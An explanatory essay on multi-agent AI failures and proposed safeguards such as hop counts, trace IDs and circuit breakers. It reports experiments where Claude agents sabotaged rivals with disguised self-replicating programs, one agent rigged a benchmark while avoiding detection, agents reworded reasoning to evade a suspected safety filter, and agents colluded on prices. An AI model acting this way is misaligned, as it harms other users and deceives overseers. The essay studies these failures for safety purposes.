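The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each copy to convert the server part of an application from Python to another programming language. The target languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. The application ran on a fourth machine that all three copies could change. The copies did not know about each other at first, and nobody had told them that their tasks conflicted.

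The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. The models included the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. All of them quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose.

### How each agent's defence provoked the next

Suppose the TypeScript agent installs its version, and the Rust agent then replaces it. The Rust agent is only carrying out its task, but the TypeScript agent treats the change as an attack. It restores its version and starts a program that removes any replacement. When the Rust agent's version keeps disappearing, it has good evidence of deliberate interference, so it responds with a stronger measure.

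This feedback loop starts when an agent wrongly believes that another agent is working against it, and acting on that belief makes it true. After the first countermeasure, even an agent that examines the evidence carefully will conclude that it has an opponent. As in the booksellers' price spiral, the loop can escalate even if the number of actions per round stays the same, because each countermeasure can be more severe than the last.

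In the experiment, agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that automatically shut down their rivals' work. They also disguised some of their programs, in some cases as another agent's. Anthropic describes part of this as self-replicating malware. The disguises could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent for the damage.

Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted by TechRadar, warned that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. Such an understanding would have prevented the sabotage here, but the tasks would still have been incompatible. Each agent had a legitimate instruction, so someone with authority over all three had to choose a language.

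### Force, surrender or truce

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by locking the others out, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or time ran out before the conflict was settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

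In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, so the high truce rate does not mean that Mythos 5 avoided sabotage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

Agents could agree to truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. They left apologies in text files or in the notes that accompany code changes. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a disguised background program.

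Such notes would help an owner work out what had happened, but Anthropic describes them only in runs that ended well. An owner might have none after a run that ended by force, when they would be most useful. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told TechRadar that the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards, which does not fit the runs with notes.

Agents can also reach a truce without involving their owners in the decision. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the application perform best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. After it won, the other two agents gave up the application. This ended the conflict, but two of the three instructions went unfulfilled and no person had chosen Rust.

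### Evidence from real use

The researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting tasks, and the agents had enough access to lock each other out. Anthropic reports no runs in which it told the agents about each other from the start or gave them less access. The experiment therefore does not show how often ordinary users' agents would interfere with each other, or how much a simple warning would help.

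However, Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment. This was probably the "multiagent turf war" described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier. The company had asked many Mythos 5 agents to solve maths problems, and a faulty set-up started some of them in the same folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call the model. Agents shut down others using the same resources and tried to protect themselves with disguised programs and decoys.

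These agents got in each other's way by accident. Nobody had given them conflicting goals, and they could all have solved their problems. Some thought a safety filter was stopping their programs because of certain words in their reasoning, so they began using different words. This didn't help, because the other agents were causing the programs to stop.

Mythos 5 was also the model that nearly always reached a truce in the later experiment, so a high truce rate in one setting may not carry over to another. The agents solving maths problems may have been an earlier version of it, though, since Anthropic used several before the release.

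Such conflicts seem to be rare at Anthropic. Its automated monitoring covered most of the model's internal use and found only this one case. The system card does not specify whether it occurred during a test or ordinary work. The rate could be higher elsewhere, particularly where more agents share a system.

### Copies of a model that make the same choice

Agents can also disrupt a shared system without hostility, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of changes to the code. Nicholas Carlini describes a similar problem in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a project in which 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

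Correlated responses from AI agents can overload shared infrastructure. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or one for about every 20,500 requests. A feedback loop may have made this worse, as with retries in the AWS outage. Each additional request lowered the chance that any one would succeed, which gave the agents more reason to keep asking.

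Acting alike can waste capacity even when every agent responds sensibly to accurate information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. The published figures imply that service A could complete six jobs and service B two. The agents had avoided A because an old report listed its capacity as zero, but a newer record showed that A had completed a job. If all nine then chose A, three jobs failed and B went unused. If each agent had chosen A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

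Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than in its experiments, because they will have different information and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Agreements on price

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, sellers normally undercut each other until the price is close to their cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

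When the agents had no private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs can reach the same price by competing. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price stayed above wholesale, which Anthropic does not report for these runs.

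Training may affect how readily agents collude. William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. In this test, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

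### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The agents in the language experiment interfered too readily. Agents can also do too little if each treats a problem as someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams whose members all worked towards the same goal.

One task measured which of two conflicting goals agents would sacrifice. The agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445.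 A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, half the number with sepsis.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. They ran each set-up about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

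To find out why, the researchers had another model check the agents' logs for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed missed patients and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

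This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause but does not prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model that read the logs also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The researchers then asked the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and free to change anyone's code. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work, the gain was 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, perhaps because each agent still left it to the others.

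The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. The three behaviours explained only 16% of the average gap. A safety lead alone improved the result by 1.5 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance, but a lead and a document together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

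All the models were Anthropic's. The model with the largest gap in the first task had the smallest in the second, so a developer cannot assume that a team of agents will be safe because one agent is, or because the team did well on another task. Anderson draws a similar lesson from recent security incidents, in which groups of agents did not always have the safety properties of their individual members.

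### A separate agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, against a single coordinator that served everyone. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The users' requests competed but left room for compromise, so the conflict was milder than in Anthropic's experiment.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best achievable value each arrangement produced.

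| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents using the OpenAI models and the Qwen model stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so it did not always hurt the group. The users whose jobs were stopped might well object, though.

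Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped in this setting. In groups of four and eight, a lead told to maximise the total value did even better than the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that without a lead, no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

A lead did not help when an agent had not read a message. In another setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order was sent this request in at least 94% of completed runs, but received it before ordering in only 47 to 67%, depending on the model. An agent that ordered without it acted on outdated information, as the delayed Enactor did in the AWS outage.

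The researchers reran orders that had failed. Opus 5 teams met the request in 46% of plain reruns and in 47% when only a lead could place the order. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, the figure rose to 73%.

Agents sometimes did worse when they could communicate more. In a simulated clinic, agents tried to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases when they could use only the shared calendar and patient notes, but in 70% when they could also message each other. The agents often had the information they needed but offered a later date. Clearer instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised success from 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which did not have these instructions, succeeded in 84% of cases.

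The comparison with a coordinator has limits, because the researchers scored most settings by the result for the whole group. An agent that puts its own user first may lower that score while doing what its user wants. A coordinator or lead also needs every user's cooperation. Paliskara and colleagues point out that developers cannot count on a lead in shared systems that arise unplanned.

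## Ways to limit and record chains that cross several owners' systems

A company that runs an AI agent can log the agent's actions and the replies it receives, but not what other companies' programs do next. AWS could reconstruct its outage because it owned nearly every system in the chain. When a chain passes through several companies' systems, each company has only part of the record, and usually none can stop every program involved.

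### One order and four companies

In a hypothetical example, a café's AI agent orders 40 extra cases of oat milk from a wholesaler. The wholesaler's pricing program responds to the lower stock by raising the price on its public website by 10%. A price-alert service detects the new price and emails its subscribers, including a restaurant chain whose AI agent orders 60 cases before the price can rise further. This order lowers the stock again, so the wholesaler's program adds another 10% and the alert service sends another email, continuing the loop without any further action by the café.

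| Company | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Café | Its order and the wholesaler's confirmation | Everything that happened afterwards |
| Wholesaler | Both orders and both price rises | Why the restaurant chain ordered |
| Alert service | The prices it read and the emails it sent | Why the price rose, and who ordered after the alert |
| Restaurant chain | The alerts it received and its own order | What caused the first price rise |

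The wholesaler has the fullest log, but it contains two orders from customers with no apparent connection. Its website records may show a visit from the alert service among thousands of others, but they do not link that visit to the restaurant chain's order. The alert service's log would supply that link. Even all four logs together could not rule out that the restaurant chain would have ordered anyway.

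### When agents share a price instead of messages

The wholesaler never sent the alert service a message, but the two were still connected. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate coupling", in which agents affect each other through something they share, such as a price or a set of files.

Correlated responses, in which many agents react to the same event in the same way, could destabilise a market for insurance or household energy. Suppose many customers have agents that look for the cheapest supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. If that supplier reacts to the surge in demand by raising its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its own. Customers keep changing supplier even though each agent is doing what its owner wants.

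Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give suppliers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. They also suggest monitoring the agents' combined behaviour and slowing or pausing transactions when too many act together. However, a delay may let more agents choose the same supplier before its price changes, which would make the next swing larger.

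Both controls have to be part of the shared infrastructure, since no single customer's agent can observe the whole market. A marketplace can build them into its rules. On the open internet, however, Reid and colleagues find that no operator can by itself halt a chain that crosses several platforms. Operators have no forum for coordinating a halt, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that started one from claims over the interruption.

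Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, they propose limiting how many agents can interact, possibly by charging more when the system is busy. They also suggest controlling the size and timing of updates to the agents' models. Existing documentation usually describes one model at a time, so they want records of how AI systems depend on each other.

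Most of these ideas are untested on AI agents. Hammond and colleagues note that research on destabilising dynamics has mostly used simple AI systems in small, abstract games. Such chains may also still be uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted some companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. But the oat milk loop can form without anyone deliberately connecting the programs, because each one only has to read a price, an email or an order.

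### Markers and hop counts

Email programs can avoid sending automatic replies to messages marked as automated, usually with little harm. But a wholesaler that ignored every order marked as automated would lose business. It could instead apply stricter rules to those orders, such as asking a person to approve unusually large ones.

Some payment systems already identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets the shop, its bank and the customer's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. Outside such systems, nobody can force an agent to identify itself, because it can use the same website as a person. If the restaurant chain's agent ordered through the wholesaler's website without identifying itself, the wholesaler would treat the order as a person's.

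A hop count could end the oat milk loop. Suppose each program adds one to the count it receives, and none acts on a count of 16. The café's order starts at 0, the first price rise has a count of 1, the alert has 2 and the restaurant chain's order has 3. Each further round adds three, so the sixth price rise has a count of 16 and the loop ends there, when oat milk costs 77% more than at the start.

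For a hop count to work, every program has to pass it on, but only one has to enforce the limit. An ordinary web page shows a price without a count, so the alert service would restart the count at 0 each time. The count would reach 1 at the restaurant chain's order and 2 at the next price rise, but never go higher. As with forwarded email, a hop count also does not limit how widely a chain branches.

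Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts over 150 supporting organisations. A2A does not appear to include a hop count. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the standard, notes that an agent can pause a task to ask for more information, and that this step can repeat without limit. The two agents in the story of the $47,000 bill reportedly got stuck in a similar loop. Developers who use A2A therefore still need their own turn limits.

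### An identifier for the original task

Programs can link the steps of a chain by passing an identifier from one to the next. A common format is Trace Context, from the web standards body W3C. Each request carries a trace ID, which stays the same along the chain, and a parent ID, which identifies the step that made the request. The agent toolkit AG2 can add these to A2A requests, so the receiving program links its records to the caller's.

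In the oat milk example, the wholesaler could display the trace ID of the café's order next to the new price. If the alert service and the restaurant chain both passed the ID on, the restaurant chain's order would arrive with the same ID as the café's. The wholesaler's program could then detect the loop while it was happening and stop raising the price. If the alert service dropped the ID, the restaurant chain's order would look like the start of a new chain of events.

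Prices are also hard to trace because they often have many causes. If the wholesaler raised its price after 30 orders together reduced its stock, no single order would be the parent. The parent field has room for only one order, so naming any of the 30 would mislead investigators.

A2A has its own identifiers, but they cover less. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to version 1.0, each task has an ID and a context ID. A client can use the context ID to list the tasks in one conversation, but only those it has permission to see. The café could therefore look up its own order but not the restaurant chain's.

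A2A's optional Traceability extension can reveal more. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes how an agent records the tools and other agents it used for a task. If those agents also support the extension, their records can appear inside the first agent's. The café might learn, for example, that the wholesaler's agent had contacted a delivery company. But the record covers only work done on the request, so it would not include the restaurant chain's later order.

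Another developer, Aion, has an extension with the same name that instead sends the trace ID forward to each agent and does not return trace data to the caller. The companies would need shared logs to join their records.

Even a complete trace has limited use if a company can alter its part afterwards. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five agent standards and found that none fully supported audit records that reveal tampering. They rated A2A as having no support because its Traceability extension links records without protecting them. Their test was strict, since the records also had to be detailed enough to replay how a group of agents reached a decision.

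Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its own records cryptographically, so that others can detect later changes. A signature commits the company to its account of what happened, but does not prove that a recorded action took place.

### Agent identifiers tied to an operator

Investigators can use an agent identifier to find out whom to ask about a step, much as Wikipedia's rules on named operators let people do for its bots. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named owner responsible for it. Otherwise, a company with 50 identical purchasing agents might know that one of them placed an order but not which one.

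Under A2A, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. Anyone could write a false one, and the Agentic AI Foundation calls a card without a digital signature "a suggestion". *A2ABreak* points out that A2A also verifies only direct contacts. If a broker's agent passed on the café's order, the wholesaler would verify the broker but not the café.

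Several proposed standards would go further. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) describes a draft that would give each agent a permanent ID, independent of the infrastructure the agent runs on. Other drafts would let programs look up agents through DNS, the internet's address system.

An identifier is of little use unless recipients trust its issuer. Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents on the open internet. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Withdrawing an agent's identifier is also hard, because the issuer can't notify everyone who might check it. Identifiers that expire quickly reduce this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

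Agents without identifiers can still take part in a chain, and owners with something to hide have the most reason to avoid using identifiers. Partial adoption is useful because each identified agent gives investigators one more company to contact. For example, if only the restaurant chain's agent had an identifier, the wholesaler could ask the restaurant chain why it ordered and learn about the alert.

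### Rate and spending limits

A company can limit its own agents and programs without anyone else's cooperation. The wholesaler could limit itself to one price increase a week, the alert service could send at most one alert per product per month, or the restaurant chain could cap its spending on oat milk. Any one of these limits would slow or end the loop, even if the other companies had none. A spending cap on the café's agent would not help, because the agent acted only once.

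Limits on individual agents are weaker when one owner can run many. Reid and colleagues cite a security investigation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. A limit of ten orders a day per agent would allow an owner with 88 agents to place 880 orders a day. The limit would therefore have to apply to the owner, which requires reliable identifiers.

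Reid and colleagues warn that a company whose agents hold back from using a shared resource will lose out to companies whose agents do not, so they argue that the shared infrastructure should enforce quotas or charge for use. A limit on each agent still allows a correlated response, because 10,000 agents that may each change supplier once a day could all do so in the same minute.

### Circuit breakers across several platforms

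A circuit breaker can respond to the combined effect of many agents. If the wholesaler in the example sold through an online marketplace, the marketplace could pause sales of oat milk after the price rose by 30% in a day, which would stop the loop after the third price rise. The marketplace would not need to know why the price was rising or which agents were involved.

The pause might achieve little if a second marketplace stayed open, because the agents could buy there instead. For this reason, regulators require US stock exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time, but marketplaces for ordinary goods have no such arrangement.

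Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a circuit breaker's thresholds secret when it protects a shared resource, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But secrecy would make it harder for a company to plan around a pause or show that one was a mistake.

### Shared incident reports

Incident reports can help investigators match up records after a chain has ended. If the wholesaler told its customers and the alert service about the unusual price rises, they could compare times and save the relevant logs before they were routinely deleted. The reports would come too late to stop this loop but could help the companies prevent another.

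Reid and colleagues recommend that companies in a shared system agree in advance to report incidents, because a failure that began elsewhere may show up at only one of them. Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, mostly cover harms that are already public. Companies often keep quiet about failures they catch internally, partly to protect their reputations.

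If the alert service refused to take part, the other companies could establish the order of events, but they would not have the emails unless the restaurant chain had kept its copies. US regulators can require exchanges and brokers to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, but no authority appears to have similar power over every company whose agents might join a chain. Agent standards do not solve this problem either. Kang and Diponegoro list four official example extensions to A2A, and none is for incident reports or circuit breakers.

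### Privacy, secrecy, cost and false alarms

Linking records across companies can reveal private information. A trace might show that a pharmacy customer later contacted a particular clinic, even if neither company shared a name. It could also reveal a company's suppliers to its competitors. Reid and colleagues add that agents often disclose private details by being helpful, for example when they explain why a person is unavailable.

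Companies can reduce these risks by using a random ID for each task and keeping detailed logs to themselves until an incident occurs. The logs do not always need to include message content. In an example from a proposal for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, a log entry records an agent's model, response time and number of tokens. The entry's trace ID links it to a later command to delete customer data. An investigator could follow these steps without reading the conversation, although a command's timing and name can still be sensitive.

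Companies can address some problems without sharing a full trace. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This approach could help companies notice that many agents were acting together, but it would not identify which order started a chain.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save on storage costs. If four companies each kept a random 10% of their records, they would have a full record of only one chain in 10,000. Trace Context includes a flag that later programs can read to decide whether to keep a trace. If all four companies followed the flag, they would have a full record of one chain in ten. A company could also keep every trace for a few days and delete most of them if no problem appeared.

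False alarms are harder to avoid, because harmful chains are probably rare. Suppose a monitor examines a million chains a day, of which ten are harmful. If it detects all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, about 99% of its total. Pausing every flagged chain would interrupt a lot of ordinary business. A graduated response would do less harm, for example by slowing a flagged chain first, then asking a person to check it, and halting it only if it kept growing.

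### What an agent can truthfully report

The café's agent could not observe what the other companies' programs did, so it can truthfully report that it ordered 40 cases and when the wholesaler's system confirmed the order, but not that the order had no other effects. "I received no error messages" would be accurate, but the café's owner might take it to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

If the agent checks the price an hour later, it can report that the price has risen by 10%, but it should not say that its order caused the rise without evidence from the wholesaler. If the wholesaler's agent returns a record of its actions, the café's agent should present that record as the wholesaler's account, not as something it observed itself.

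The agent could name the specific effect it was unable to check, such as "The wholesaler changes its prices automatically, and I can't tell whether this order affected them." Readers would soon ignore a general warning that any action may have unknown effects, because it would always be true. The agent could also include the order's trace ID, the time of its last check and any scheduled jobs it left running. If the price kept rising, the owner would then know which company to ask and what to switch off.
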